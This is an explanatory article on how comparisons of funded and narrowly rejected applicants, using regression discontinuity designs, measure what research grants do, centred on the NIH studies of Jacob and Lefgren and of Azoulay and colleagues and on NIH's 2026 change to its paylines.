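# Comparing funded and narrowly rejected applicants to measure what research funding does

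## How a funding cutoff can show what a grant changed

Comparisons of funded and narrowly rejected applicants estimate what research funding does for the people who receive it. A science agency, charity or fellowship programme usually gets more applications than it can pay for, so it asks reviewers to score them and funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Some years later, a researcher compares the papers, citations, patents or careers of applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those of applicants who scored just below it. Most of these studies concern government science grants. In principle, the method also suits fellowships and grant funds in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, provided that they scored their applicants and kept the scores.

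Funded and rejected applicants are hard to compare because funders choose whom to fund. Suppose a programme's funded applicants publish an average of 12 papers each in the five years after the decision, while its rejected applicants publish 8. The grant did not necessarily produce the 4 extra papers, because reviewers gave the money to the people who looked most likely to publish. The funder wants to know how many papers its grantees would have written anyway. What would have happened to the same applicant without the grant is called the counterfactual. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) describes each person as having two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, but a researcher sees only one of them. The counterfactual may still include funding. Some rejected applicants find another funder, or somebody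 else does the work, and this displacement makes a grant change less than it seems to.

The raw gap between the groups is therefore a sum:

raw gap = average effect of the grant on the funded + (what the funded would have published without it − what the rejected published)

The part in brackets is selection bias, the advantage the funded group would have even without the grant because reviewers picked it for its promise. If the grant added exactly one paper for everybody, the other 3 papers of the 4-paper difference would be selection bias. We can't tell from the averages of 12 and 8 alone whether the split is 1 and 3 or 3 and 1. A lottery among the applicants would remove the bias because it would choose them regardless of promise, but few funders want to hand out their money that way.

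### A merit award in 1960

In 1960, the American psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell published a method that could substitute for a lottery. They studied a scholarship competition in which students who reached a fixed test score won a merit award, and they compared the winners with the near winners. Students a point apart hardly differ in ability, schooling and other ways that students with very different scores do, and one different question on the test would have reversed the order of several of them. So if winners do better later on, and the difference appears abruptly at the cutoff, the award is the natural explanation. As Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) recount in their review *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Thistlethwaite and Campbell meant the comparison to stand in for an experiment that gave the award at random among students near the cutoff.

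The method now called regression discontinuity design estimates a treatment's effect from the jump in outcomes at the cutoff that decides who gets the treatment. Cook's *Waiting for Life to Arrive* credits Campbell with inventing the design in 1958 and describes a group at Northwestern University that worked on it until the early 1980s. Most other researchers overlooked it at first, but economists have since used it to study topics ranging from cash transfers to unemployment insurance.

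### Score, cutoff and bandwidth

The design needs a treatment, a cutoff and a running variable, which is the score or rank that the funder compares with the cutoff. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where the running variable is the peer reviewers' score. In the simplest case, the sharp design, every applicant at or above the cutoff gets the grant and nobody below it does.

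Suppose the invented programme scores proposals from 0 to 100 and funds from 70 upward. Plot each applicant's later papers against the score, and the points drift upward, because better proposals tend to come from people who publish more. If the grant does nothing, the drift carries on through 70 without a break. If the grant adds papers, the averages jump at 70, and the height of the jump is the estimate. Write X for the score, c for the cutoff, and Y(1) and Y(0) for an applicant's papers with and without the grant. The quantity in question is then

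effect at the cutoff = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

or, in words, papers with the grant minus papers without it, averaged over applicants who scored exactly c. No one can compute this directly, since nobody with a score of 70 goes without the grant. Instead the researcher takes the average that funded applicants approach as their scores fall towards 70, and subtracts the average that rejected applicants approach as their scores rise towards it.

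The subtraction is sound if average potential outcomes change smoothly through the cutoff. For example, if nobody had received money, applicants scoring 69.9 and 70.1 would have published about the same amount. Applicants scoring 40 and 95 can differ by any amount, as long as nothing except the funding changes suddenly between near misses (applicants rejected just below the cutoff) and narrow wins (applicants funded just above it).

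The bandwidth is the distance from the cutoff within which applicants are included in the calculation, and Cattaneo and colleagues count it among the most consequential choices in the analysis. Suppose the cutoff is 70, scores are evenly spread, and applicants publish a tenth of a paper more for each extra point of score, whether or not they get a grant. Comparing plain averages within 10 points of the cutoff compares funded applicants with a mean score of 75 to rejected applicants with a mean of 65, and that difference alone produces a false effect, or bias, of one paper. Within 2 points the bias shrinks to a fifth of a paper, but about four fifths of the applicants have dropped out, so chance affects the result more. The most common method, according to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), is to choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error, which counts bias and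 chance together.

Researchers reduce the bias further by fitting a straight line on each side of the cutoff, usually with more weight on the nearest applicants, and measuring the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) recommends straight lines over more elaborate curves because the curves are unreliable at the edge of the data, where the estimate is made. Thistlethwaite and Campbell had fitted their lines across the entire range of scores. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) gives the reason for abandoning that practice: observations far from the cutoff can strongly affect an estimate that concerns only the cutoff.

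An example from politics shows how far a raw gap can mislead. Cattaneo and colleagues rework data from Erik Meyersson's study of the 1994 mayoral elections in Turkey. The running variable is the margin by which an Islamic party won or lost the town, and the outcome is the share of young women who had finished high school by 2000. Towns with Islamic mayors had lower rates on average, and the rate fell as the Islamic vote rose. At the cutoff, however, an Islamic win raised the rate by an estimated 3.0 percentage points, with 795 of the 2,629 municipalities inside the bandwidth. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 6.3, so an effect of zero remains possible even with a data set larger than most funders could assemble.

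The estimate is a local effect, meaning that it holds for applicants near the cutoff. An applicant who scored 95 might have found other money within a month, or might have used the grant far better than anyone who scored 70. Cattaneo and Titiunik review several ways to extend an estimate away from the cutoff, all of which require extra assumptions. The local estimate is still useful for deciding whether to fund ten more people next year, because those ten would come from just below the current cutoff, but it is much less informative about whether the programme as a whole is worth its budget.

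### When the score does not settle the decision

Few funders follow their scores exactly. Officials may fund a proposal below the cutoff because it fills a gap in the portfolio, or a winner may take a job elsewhere and decline the grant. The design is then called fuzzy, because crossing the cutoff raises the chance of funding but does not fully determine it. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023), in the second volume of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, illustrate this with Ser Pilo Paga, a Colombian programme that paid the tuition of students with high test scores and little family wealth. Of 23,132 students who had passed the test threshold, about two thirds were poor enough to qualify. Only 40 per cent of the sample received the subsidy, all of them students who met the wealth requirement.

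The size of the jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff is the first stage. It enters the estimate as a divisor:

effect of the grant = jump in the average outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in the probability of funding at the cutoff

Suppose officials in the invented programme sometimes depart from the scores. At the cutoff, the average number of papers rises from 9.5 to 10.2, a jump of 0.7. The chance of funding rises from 10 per cent to 80 per cent, also a jump of 0.7. Dividing the jump in papers by the jump in the chance of funding gives an estimated effect of 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 paper per grant, compared with a raw gap of 4.

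Suppose the 100 applicants just below the line write 950 papers and hold 10 grants, while the 100 just above it write 1,020 papers and hold 80 grants. Dividing the 70 extra papers by the 70 extra grants gives one extra paper per grant. This calculation assumes that in each group, 10 applicants would get a grant on either side of the line, 20 would not get one on either side, and 70, whom statisticians call compliers, would get one only if they were above it. Crossing the line doesn't change whether the other 30 get a grant, so they contribute nothing to the difference in papers, and the estimate describes only the compliers.

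The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that scoring above the line never causes an applicant to lose a grant they would have received below it. The second is that crossing the line affects papers only through the grant. If applicants above the line also receive a letter praising their proposal, and those who go unfunded because the budget runs out work harder because of the letter, the formula wrongly counts their extra papers as an effect of the grant.

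The comparison has to be between applicants just above the line and those just below it, regardless of who got the grant. Comparing funded with unfunded applicants near the line would bring back selection bias, because the 10 funded applicants below the line were the ones an official thought too good to lose. The undivided jump of 0.7 papers is the average effect of landing above the line, and it rests on fewer assumptions than the effect of the grant itself.

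### Checking that the line is honest

Researchers can't directly test whether near misses and narrow wins would otherwise have fared alike, because that depends on outcomes that never happened. They look for signs of problems instead. The most obvious problem is manipulation of the scores. Lee and Lemieux, in a guide for economists, link the design's validity to the incentives of the people in it. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant who can raise a 69 has a reason to do so. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship that requires a minimum exam mark and has a procedure for appeals. If pushy parents get marks raised and also help with homework, the students just above the cutoff will do better later whether or not the scholarship helps them. Researchers then can't use the final marks for the comparison, but they can still use the original marks from before any appeal.

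Successful pushing across the cutoff should leave bunching, with too few scores just below it and too many just above. In the Turkish elections, 100 municipalities fell within two points of a tie, 53 of them Islamic wins and 47 losses, a split that could easily arise by chance. A more formal test of the density of margins also found no break at zero. This check can't detect pushing in a grant programme if the funder kept only ranks, because each rank has exactly one applicant (ties aside), however much the panel reordered them.

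Researchers can also check whether applicants' earlier traits jump at the cutoff. A grant cannot change what somebody published before applying, so a jump in earlier papers means that the two groups differed from the start. Researchers repeat the full analysis with each earlier trait as the outcome, choosing a separate bandwidth for each. Nine background traits of the Turkish municipalities, including population and the number of parties on the ballot, showed no detectable jump. In a small competition, finding no jump is only weak evidence that the groups were alike, because random variation can hide a real imbalance. Adjusting for earlier traits can also make an estimate more precise. In the Turkish data, it moved the effect only from 3.0 to 3.1 points but narrowed the interval by about a tenth, enough to exclude zero. Cattaneo and Titiunik warn that, without strong further assumptions,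 such adjustment does not fix a design whose two groups were never comparable.

Another check is to repeat the analysis at a placebo cutoff, a false line drawn among applicants on one side of the real one. These applicants all had the same treatment, so the outcome should not jump at the false line. Cattaneo and colleagues report six false lines for the Turkish elections and conclude that the outcome does not jump at any of them. But the estimates at two of these lines, 3.8 and −3.0 points, were about as large in magnitude as the real effect, and they don't count as jumps because their confidence intervals were very wide. The test was easy to pass because there were so few towns near each false line.

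Two further checks vary the sample. The first drops the observations closest to the cutoff, where any cheating would be concentrated, leaving what researchers call a donut hole. The Turkish estimate was 3.4 points without the 13 municipalities nearest to a tie. The second changes the bandwidth moderately. This should not overturn the result, though the estimate will shift somewhat because narrow bands are noisy and wide ones are biased.

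### Coarse scores and awards out of order

This comparison requires some applicants to be close to the cutoff. Suppose reviewers give whole marks from 1 to 5 and the programme funds the 4s and 5s. The closest comparison is then between everyone who got a 3 and everyone who got a 4, and reviewers probably saw a real difference between those two groups. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* notes that it is very common in practice for many people to share the same score. The usual method of following the averages right up to the cutoff has to be modified for such scores.

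Cattaneo and colleagues recommend considering local randomization as an alternative. The researcher picks a small window around the cutoff, treats the applicants inside it as if a lottery had sorted them, and compares the groups using the methods of an ordinary experiment. This avoids fitting lines through a handful of values and suits studies with few observations. However, it requires a stronger assumption, that within the window the score is unrelated to the outcome except through the treatment. That is hard to believe when comparing applicants who scored 3 with those who scored 4, but much easier when the scores are panel averages of 3.4 and 3.6, which is a reason for funders to keep the decimals.

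A study that uses a small window can detect only large effects. In a study of US Senate elections, the window around a tied vote held just 41 races, but the incumbent party's advantage was still clear, at about nine percentage points of the vote. Few grants are likely to have effects that are so easy to detect.

If officials fund some applicants out of order but leave the scores alone, the design becomes fuzzier and the estimate less precise. Suppose chance has put an error of 0.3 papers into the measured jump in outcomes. Dividing by a first stage (the jump in the chance of funding at the cutoff) of 0.7 turns this into an error of about 0.4 papers per grant. If officials use their discretion so freely that the chance of funding rises only from 40 to 60 per cent at the cutoff, the error becomes 1.5 papers, more than the effect the study was designed to detect. A weak first stage therefore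 requires many more applicants. It is far worse if officials edit the scores afterwards to match their decisions. The records will then look like a sharp design, with every favoured applicant above the cutoff, and the judgments of promise that the cutoff should have kept out will bias the estimate.

### Matching when there is no cutoff

Many programmes never scored applicants finely, or did not keep the scores. Researchers then often match funded people with unfunded people who have similar recorded traits, such as field, career stage, institution and earlier papers. Other studies adjust for those traits statistically. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, on a Russian programme in medicine, found no difference in later articles or citations between awarded and rejected applicants, even after adjusting for the number of articles each group had published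 before the competition. It also found that effects in the wider literature varied considerably, up to a gain of six articles for successful applicants in one physics programme.

A matched comparison works only if the recorded traits include everything that influenced both the award and the later work. This is a strong assumption, because reviewers are supposed to look for what a publication list leaves out. They read the proposal, perhaps meet the applicant, and fund the one with the better idea. Suppose that pairing the invented programme's applicants on earlier papers shrinks the gap from 4 papers to 2. The remaining 2 may be due to the grant or to qualities that the reviewers saw and the database did not record, and further pairing on the same traits cannot separate these effects. A cutoff design does not require this assumption. Applicants may differ in unrecorded ways, such as ambition,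 originality or family wealth, as long as those differences do not change abruptly at the cutoff.

Matching, however, can cover every funded person who has a similar unfunded counterpart, while a cutoff study covers only those near the cutoff. It can also be used for programmes that kept no scores. The two methods fail under different conditions, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

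### The records that a study needs

A funder's choice of which records to keep can determine whether anyone will be able to evaluate it years later. A cutoff study needs four kinds of record.

- Scores for every applicant, including the rejected, as they stood before anybody appealed or revised them, and with as many decimals as the reviewers produced.
- The rule that the funder applied in each round. In Colombia the wealth line stood at 40.75 in rural areas, 57.21 in the main metropolitan areas and 56.32 in other towns, and the researchers could combine the regions only because they knew all three values and could measure each student's distance from the right one. If applicants also had to pass a second test, the rule includes that too.
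- The final decision on every application, with a note of who won and declined and who received money from below the line. Without it there is no first stage to divide by.
- Outcomes for both groups, gathered in the same way. Grantees file reports and rejected applicants do not, so a public source such as a publication database is safer than the funder's own files. The search should also pick up money from other funders, and it should cover everybody who applied. Following only the people who later apply again can create a false association, known as collider bias, because rejection itself influences who comes back.

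## NIH grants near the payline: publications and patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept most of these records for decades. Its files hold the reviewers' score for every application that received one, the funding decision, and the applicant's other NIH awards before and after. Economists have used the files to compare how many papers individual applicants on either side of the cutoff published. They have also compared areas of research that were lucky or unlucky at the cutoff by counting the patents that companies later took out.

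### Scores and paylines

NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of them responsible for a disease or a part of the body, and Congress gives each its own budget. The institutes fund the research, but about 180 standing committees of scientists, called study sections, do most of the scoring. Each study section covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, so it scores applications about many diseases, and each institute chooses among applications scored by many study sections.

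In the 1980s and 1990s, reviewers marked each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and NIH averaged the marks and multiplied by 100 to get a priority score. It converted the scores of research grant applications into percentiles, which rank an application against others that the same study section had recently reviewed, so that institutes could compare applications from different study sections. Reviewers typically left the weakest half of research grant applications unscored. Marks now run from 1 to 9, and a committee generally discusses only the better half of its applications.

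An institute then funded applications in order of their percentiles until its money ran out. The payline is the worst score it normally funded in a given year. According to NIH (2025), about half of the institutes set a payline in advance, after estimating how much of the budget earlier multi-year grants would use and how many applications would arrive. At the others, a researcher can work out the line afterwards from the scores of the funded applications.

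Institute directors could depart from this order. They might pass over an application because several others proposed similar work, or fund one that missed the payline because it suited the institute's mission. Rejected applicants could also revise and resubmit their proposals, so an institute sometimes funded someone on a last attempt ahead of a newcomer with a better score who could try again later.

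### Twenty years of applications

Jacob and Lefgren began with all applications from 1980 to 2000 for two kinds of grant, the R01 and the F32. The R01, NIH's standard research grant, funds a specific project for up to five years, and the average award in their data was $1.7 million. The F32 is a fellowship that supports a scientist who has just finished graduate training for up to three years. They analysed both in a 2007 working paper and published the results as separate articles in 2011.

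No single payline applied across NIH. The cutoff differed by institute, year and type of grant, and for R01s often by branch or programme within an institute. Jacob and Lefgren reconstructed each one as the score of the last application that would have won if nobody had departed from the order. If a branch funded 40 applications, its cutoff is roughly the 40th best score, even if the branch actually skipped the 38th application and funded the 45th. They then put all the competitions on one scale:

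normalised score = priority score − cutoff score

Subtracting a cutoff of 175 turns a score of 160 into −15 and a score of 190 into +15. The cutoff is then zero for every institute and year, and negative scores are on the funded side. Using dozens of cutoffs also guards against coincidence, because something other than funding might change at a score of 175 in one institute but is unlikely to change at the cutoff of every institute in every year.

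Jacob and Lefgren dropped 18,832 R01 applications that had no score. The database they used to find applicants' papers listed authors only by surname and initials, and 1,662 different people called Smith had applied to NIH. To limit false matches, they kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer applicants, which left about 45 per cent. The remaining false matches make the estimates noisier but should not bias them, because scientists with namesakes are equally likely to fall on either side of the cutoff.

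Jacob and Lefgren also removed 5,089 applications from institutes and years in which more than a tenth of decisions went against the scores. This makes the jump in funding at the cutoff sharper, but it means the R01 results describe the parts of NIH that followed the scores most closely. After all exclusions, the sample had 13,462 fellowship applications from 12,189 people and 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 people.

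### The cutoff as an instrument

Jacob and Lefgren estimated the effect of a grant in two ways. The first was an ordinary regression:

papers in the next five years = B × funded + smooth curve in the score + applicant's traits + error

"Funded" is 1 for applicants who got the grant and 0 for the rest, and B is the number of papers that the grant added. The traits include age, degree, department, earlier papers and earlier funding. As in a matched comparison, differences in promise that these traits don't capture can be mistaken for an effect of the grant. This is a concern because directors who funded applications out of order presumably had reasons for choosing them.

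The second method used the cutoff as an instrument, meaning something that changes the chance of funding and affects later papers by no other route. A preliminary regression predicted funding from which side of the cutoff an application fell on, holding the same curve and traits constant. The main regression then used only this predicted funding, so that officials' private judgments of applicants would not bias the estimate. This is the fuzzy design from the previous section, applied to a wide range of scores.

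For fellowships, the chance of funding jumped by 34 percentage points at the cutoff. Many young scientists on the winning side took a job instead: 26 per cent of them either got no offer or declined it. Institutes followed the scores more closely for R01s, where only 4 per cent of applications on the winning side failed and 8 per cent on the losing side succeeded. Even so, the R01 first stage was only 16 points, because Jacob and Lefgren counted an application as funded if it ever won, and many losers revised their proposals and won later. Their results table puts that share at 48 per cent. (Their text gives 24 per cent, but only the higher figure fits with the 72 per cent of all R01 applications in the sample that eventually won.)

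Resubmission also determines whom the R01 estimate describes. The estimate covers applicants who, after losing, would have remained without the grant, either because they failed again or because they never reapplied. It excludes those who would have revised their applications and won. Some of those who never reapplied may already have had other funding, so Jacob and Lefgren suspect the grant did less for the applicants the estimate covers than for near misses in general.

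Because the jump in the chance of funding at the R01 cutoff was small, the study also used a change in slope. A better score raises the chance of eventually winning a grant on the losing side of the cutoff, but makes little difference on the winning side, where almost everybody already has one. If grants produce papers, the number of papers should therefore rise faster with better scores on the losing side. Using the slope adds precision, but it assumes that the relation between scores and papers doesn't bend near the cutoff for some other reason. If it does, the regression will wrongly count the bend as an effect of funding.

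### What the grants bought

The table gives the main results for the five years after the application, with standard errors in brackets. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of an estimate.

| Grant and outcome | Average for unsuccessful applicants | Ordinary regression | Cutoff as instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (F32), papers | 4.56 | 0.65 (0.10) | 0.86 (0.41) |
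| Fellowship (F32), citations | 200 | 5.2 (7.3) | 22.8 (28.9) |
| Research grant (R01), papers | 14.5 | 1.18 (0.14) | 0.85 (0.98) |
| Research grant (R01), citations | 485 | 49.5 (8.6) | 37.8 (62.3) |

Jacob and Lefgren's separate article on fellowships, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), suggests that the fellowships raised output by just under one paper, or about 20 per cent, on a base of four or five. The instrumented estimate was only just statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither method detected an effect on citations. The gain in papers seems to have lasted, although the instrumented estimate for years six to ten, 1.2 papers on a base of 5.8, was not statistically significant at the usual level.

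Jacob and Lefgren report that a $1.7 million R01 grant led to about one more publication in five years, a gain of 7 per cent. Funded R01 applicants published 2.58 more papers than unfunded ones. Controlling for score, institute and year reduced the gap to 1.61, and adding applicants' traits and earlier record reduced it to 1.18, so more than half of the apparent effect was selection bias.

The two methods agree on R01s, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The interval around the instrumented estimate runs from −1.07 to 2.77 papers, or from a 7 per cent loss to a 19 per cent gain. By a common rule of thumb, a study will probably detect a true effect only if the effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error, so the effect here would have to be about 2.7 papers. Even with almost 55,000 applications, the cutoff estimate could not distinguish a grant that added one paper from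 a grant that added none. The claim of a small positive effect therefore rests mainly on the ordinary regression. The cutoff estimate does give a useful upper limit, since a grant of this size could easily have been expected to raise output by more than a fifth.

The fellowship estimate is more precise than the R01 estimate, even though it uses a quarter as many applications. This is partly because its first stage is larger and partly because the number of papers varies less among young scientists. The standard deviation among unsuccessful applicants was 4.5 papers for fellowships and 15 for R01s. Any funder studying only a few hundred applicants will get a more precise estimate by choosing an outcome that varies little.

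The evidence on later careers is less settled. Jacob and Lefgren found no sign that fellows received more NIH money six to ten years after applying. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which covers applicants from 1996 to 2008, reports that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. The two studies cover different periods and measure different outcomes, and a higher chance of winning an award need not produce a visible increase in average dollars. Jacob and Lefgren also estimated the effect on the chance of any later NIH funding. They found a gain of 4 points when they treated the award as unrelated to applicants' promise, but less than half a point, with a wide margin of error, when they used the cutoff.

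### An effect on papers already written

Jacob and Lefgren also ran the instrumented analysis on papers from before the application, which the grant could not have affected. For R01s, receiving the grant appeared to reduce the number of papers in the ten years before the application by 5.5, with a standard error of 2.2, on a base of about 25. It also appeared to reduce earlier NIH funding by about $300,000. These false effects mean the comparison was slightly biased against the winners, who started from weaker records than the curve in the scores implied.

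Adding the earlier record to the regression corrects for part of this. The instrumented estimate for R01s was −2.3 papers with only the score, institute and year held constant, and +0.85 with the full set of traits. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the control variables, which a cutoff design is supposed to avoid. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that the instrumented estimate is probably too low and the ordinary one too high, so the true effect lies between them. Their view of the direction of the errors is reasonable, but the lower bound is itself very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.98.

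The width of the window probably contributes to the problem. Jacob and Lefgren included R01 applications up to 200 points from the cutoff, so with a cutoff of 175, the window runs from 100, the best possible score, to 375. Over that range, the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Their main analysis used a quadratic. A straight line gave −0.26 papers, a cubic 0.24 and a fourth-order curve 1.49, but the standard errors were large enough that these differences are unremarkable. A narrower range of scores gave 0.90 with a standard error of 1.44.

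The fellowship result is the more trustworthy of the two. Before applying, fellows had published half a paper more than comparable applicants, but chance could explain that difference, and the measures of earlier productivity taken together showed no significant imbalance. The estimated effect was positive in every variation of the analysis, ranging from 0.66 to 1.91 papers. Fellows' possible head start suggests that the true effect is somewhat less than one paper.

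### When rejected applicants find other money

Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small R01 effect to displacement. Funders compete to support good scientists, so if NIH turns down a promising project, another agency, a foundation or the applicant's university may pay for it, or a co-author with a grant may cover the costs. The comparison at the cutoff then measures the added value of an NIH grant over the applicant's next best option.

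A small calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose a laboratory writes 15 papers in five years with a grant's worth of money and 10 without it, so the money is worth 5 papers. Of 100 near misses, 80 find the same amount elsewhere. Together they write 80 × 15 + 20 × 10 = 1,400 papers, or 14 each, while the narrow wins write 15 each. The measured effect is

5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 paper

or, in words, the effect of having the money multiplied by the share of near misses who fail to replace it. The result would also be 1 if the money were worth only one paper and nobody replaced it. Counts of papers cannot separate the two cases, and they have opposite implications. In one, money matters a great deal to research. In the other, it hardly matters to people near the cutoff.

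The comparison also doesn't show what NIH adds to research as a whole. Suppose NIH supports another 100 of these laboratories, and other funders have fixed budgets and a queue of equally good applicants. The other funders would have supported 80 of the 100, and can now support 80 other laboratories that would have had nothing. In total, 100 more laboratories have money, and they write 500 more papers. A study of NIH applicants would show a gain of only 100 papers, from the 20 applicants that would otherwise have had no money.

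Jacob and Lefgren tested this explanation by looking for other funding that could have replaced the R01. Winning an R01 reduced an applicant's later funding from the National Science Foundation, another large US agency, by about $22,000. This is little more than 1 per cent of the average R01, so most of any replacement must have come from elsewhere. They then took a random sample of researchers from the three largest institutes and read the acknowledgements in their papers published three to five years after the application. The papers listed an average of 2.45 funding sources. Winners' papers were 18 percentage points more likely to acknowledge NIH, but the share of papers with at least one funder of any kind was practically the same for winners and losers, at a little over 80 per cent.

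This is consistent with displacement but does not establish it. Projects abandoned for lack of money produced no papers, and so no acknowledgements. The comparison also counts funders rather than dollars, so a small university grant acknowledged in a loser's paper would count the same as $1.7 million acknowledged in a winner's. Jacob and Lefgren point out that more than 80 per cent of R01 applicants published at least two papers in those years. That shows that most losers stayed active, but not that they carried out the projects NIH had rejected.

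The contrast between the two grants provides some further support. R01 applicants averaged 46 years old, and 78 per cent had received NIH money in the previous five years, while fellowship applicants averaged 32 and only 2 per cent had. For most fellows, the stipend was probably their main or only funding, so the money was harder to replace after a rejection, and the proportional effect of winning was larger. Other differences could produce the same pattern, since a fellowship pays for a person's time at the start of a career while an R01 expands an existing laboratory.

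### From applicants to research areas

Counting an applicant's own papers misses most of the benefits that justify public spending on research. Other scientists build on a discovery, companies turn it into products, and the benefit may appear decades later in a different field. Comparing applicants can even understate a grant's effect if rejected applicants learn from the results of funded ones, because this narrows the gap between them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) therefore compared research areas and counted the patents of drug and biotechnology companies.

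They defined an area as one disease, one scientific topic and one year. In practice, an area is the grants that one institute awarded in one year to applications that one study section reviewed, such as cancer research on cell signalling in 1995. Their data covered patents up to 2012 and 153,076 grants awarded from 1980 to 2005, which fell into 14,085 areas.

Research areas that receive more money may already be more promising, so selection can bias comparisons between areas as well as between applicants. An ordinary cutoff design could not solve this problem because the payline applies to individual applications, not to whole areas. Azoulay and colleagues instead used chance variation in how NIH ranks applications. An institute compares applications by their rank within their own study section, and this rank depends partly on which other applications the section happened to review.

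Suppose the National Cancer Institute has money for one more grant and must choose between two applications. One, on cell signalling, ranked 8th in its study section. The other, on tumour physiology, had a better raw score but ranked 10th in a different study section, where applications about other diseases were unusually strong. The institute funds the cell-signalling application because it ranked higher. The strength of applications unrelated to cancer has therefore determined which area of cancer research gets the grant.

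To isolate this luck, Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side of every institute's payline in every year. An area's windfall is the money it received from applications in this window, which on average made up 5.6 per cent of the area's funding. A promising area might still have more applications near the payline, or better ones, so they compared areas with the same number of applications in the window and held constant the applications' average raw scores and average ranks within study sections. They also controlled for lasting differences between combinations of disease and topic, and for anything that changed for a whole disease or a whole topic in a given year. They then used the remaining differences in windfall money as an instrument for the area's total funding.

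If windfalls are luck, an area's windfall in one year should not predict its funding in earlier or later years. It did not, and it was also unrelated to the money the area received from applications far from the payline. These checks matter because the windfall includes every grant NIH awarded in the window, including any past the payline that a director chose to fund because the field was exciting. Such choices would mean that the windfall was not purely luck. But a director who made them would probably have favoured the field for several years, and the windfall would then have predicted funding in other years.

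### Tracing grants to patents

Azoulay and colleagues linked grants to patents in two steps, using the grants that scientists acknowledge in their papers and the papers that patents cite. They could therefore trace a patent to the institute, study section and year of a grant, however much later the patent came and whatever disease it concerned. About 43 per cent of grants led to a paper that a patent cited. Even after 20 years, less than 5 per cent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

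Direct links between grants and patents cannot show whether NIH funding caused a patent. If the agency had not paid for the research, a company might have done it and patented the same drug. So the study also counted related patents, which cite papers similar in subject to the NIH-funded ones, regardless of who funded those papers. If public money replaced private research, extra funding would leave the total number of related patents unchanged.

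In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred instrumented estimate, an additional $10 million for a research area raised the total number of related company patents by 2.3. The average grant in their data was about $1.6 million, so this is roughly one patent for every two or three grants. An ordinary regression with the same controls gave 3.6. For patents with a direct link to NIH-funded papers, the figures were 2.0 with the instrument and 2.5 without it. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the institute had meant to target, so a study confined to a single disease would have missed them.

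These figures depend on how credit for a patent is divided among research areas. A patent in the data cites 14 papers on average, often from several areas. The study gave each of N areas 1/N of the patent, which assumes that one piece of research could have replaced another. If every piece was indispensable, each area deserves credit for the whole patent, and the ordinary estimate for directly linked patents rises from 2.5 to 18.4 per $10 million. The smaller number is more cautious, but there is no way to tell from the data which assumption is closer to the truth.

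Another weakness of the count of related patents is that it may rise with the number of grants in an area even if companies behave exactly as they would have otherwise. The search for similar papers starts from the papers those grants produced, so more grants give it more starting points.

With that reservation, the result is evidence against complete displacement. If other funders had fully replaced every grant that missed the payline, areas with a windfall would have had no more research than areas without one, and companies would have had no reason to patent more in them. Other funders may have replaced some of the grants, which would already have lowered the estimate of 2.3. The study is less able to detect movement between areas. If a windfall draws scientists or companies away from another field, the estimate does not subtract the patents they would have produced there.

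The two designs therefore suit different decisions. A funder deciding whether a kind of grant helps its recipients needs the comparison of applicants, which can also measure the effects on fellows and senior scientists separately. That comparison cannot show who benefited from the research, or how much research would have happened without the funder. The comparison of areas captures only the part of the wider benefit that ends in company patents, and it cannot show whether the grants changed anybody's career. Few funders outside medicine have the three things it requires: thousands of areas, a fixed rule for ranking applications, and a field in which companies routinely file patents that cite the research they use.

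### After the payline

NIH has since abandoned the paylines on which both studies depended. NIH (2025) told its institutes that, starting with the January 2026 round of decisions, they "must not rely on" paylines when planning which applications to fund. They are to weigh the reviewers' full comments alongside the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and existing funding, and the geographic spread of grants. Directors still make the final decision. By August 2026, NIH (2026) described the institutes' paylines as no longer in use.

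The lack of a published payline would not by itself prevent a study, since Jacob and Lefgren reconstructed their cutoffs from the awards. But they did need the chance of funding to change sharply at some score. If directors now balance scores against many other considerations, that chance will probably rise gradually as scores improve. The windfalls in the patent study would also disappear, because they arose from institutes funding applications in strict order of rank.

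A further proposal, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), could create a new cutoff by sorting applications into "most competitive" (the top 25 per cent of scores), "competitive" (the next 25 per cent) and "not discussed". Reviewers would still score applications and NIH would still average the scores, but it would not release the average to applicants, institute staff or advisory councils. The proposal is open for comment until 13 October 2026.

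If officials see only the category, an application just inside the top quarter may have a much better chance of funding than one just outside it. Researchers with access to the hidden scores could then compare the two groups. This comparison would be cleaner than the old one in one respect, because officials could not adjust their decisions to small differences in scores they never saw. But NIH would also tell applicants their category, and being labeled "most competitive" might encourage a scientist to persist or help them persuade another funder. The comparison would then mix any effect of the label with the effect of the grant.

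Such a study would also require NIH to keep the hidden averages and let researchers use them. Researchers can still make the old comparison with applications from before 2026. Jacob and Lefgren's applications end in 2000 and the patent study's grants end in 2005, so neither covers the two decades of decisions after 2005.

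## A Dutch early-career grant and other national programmes

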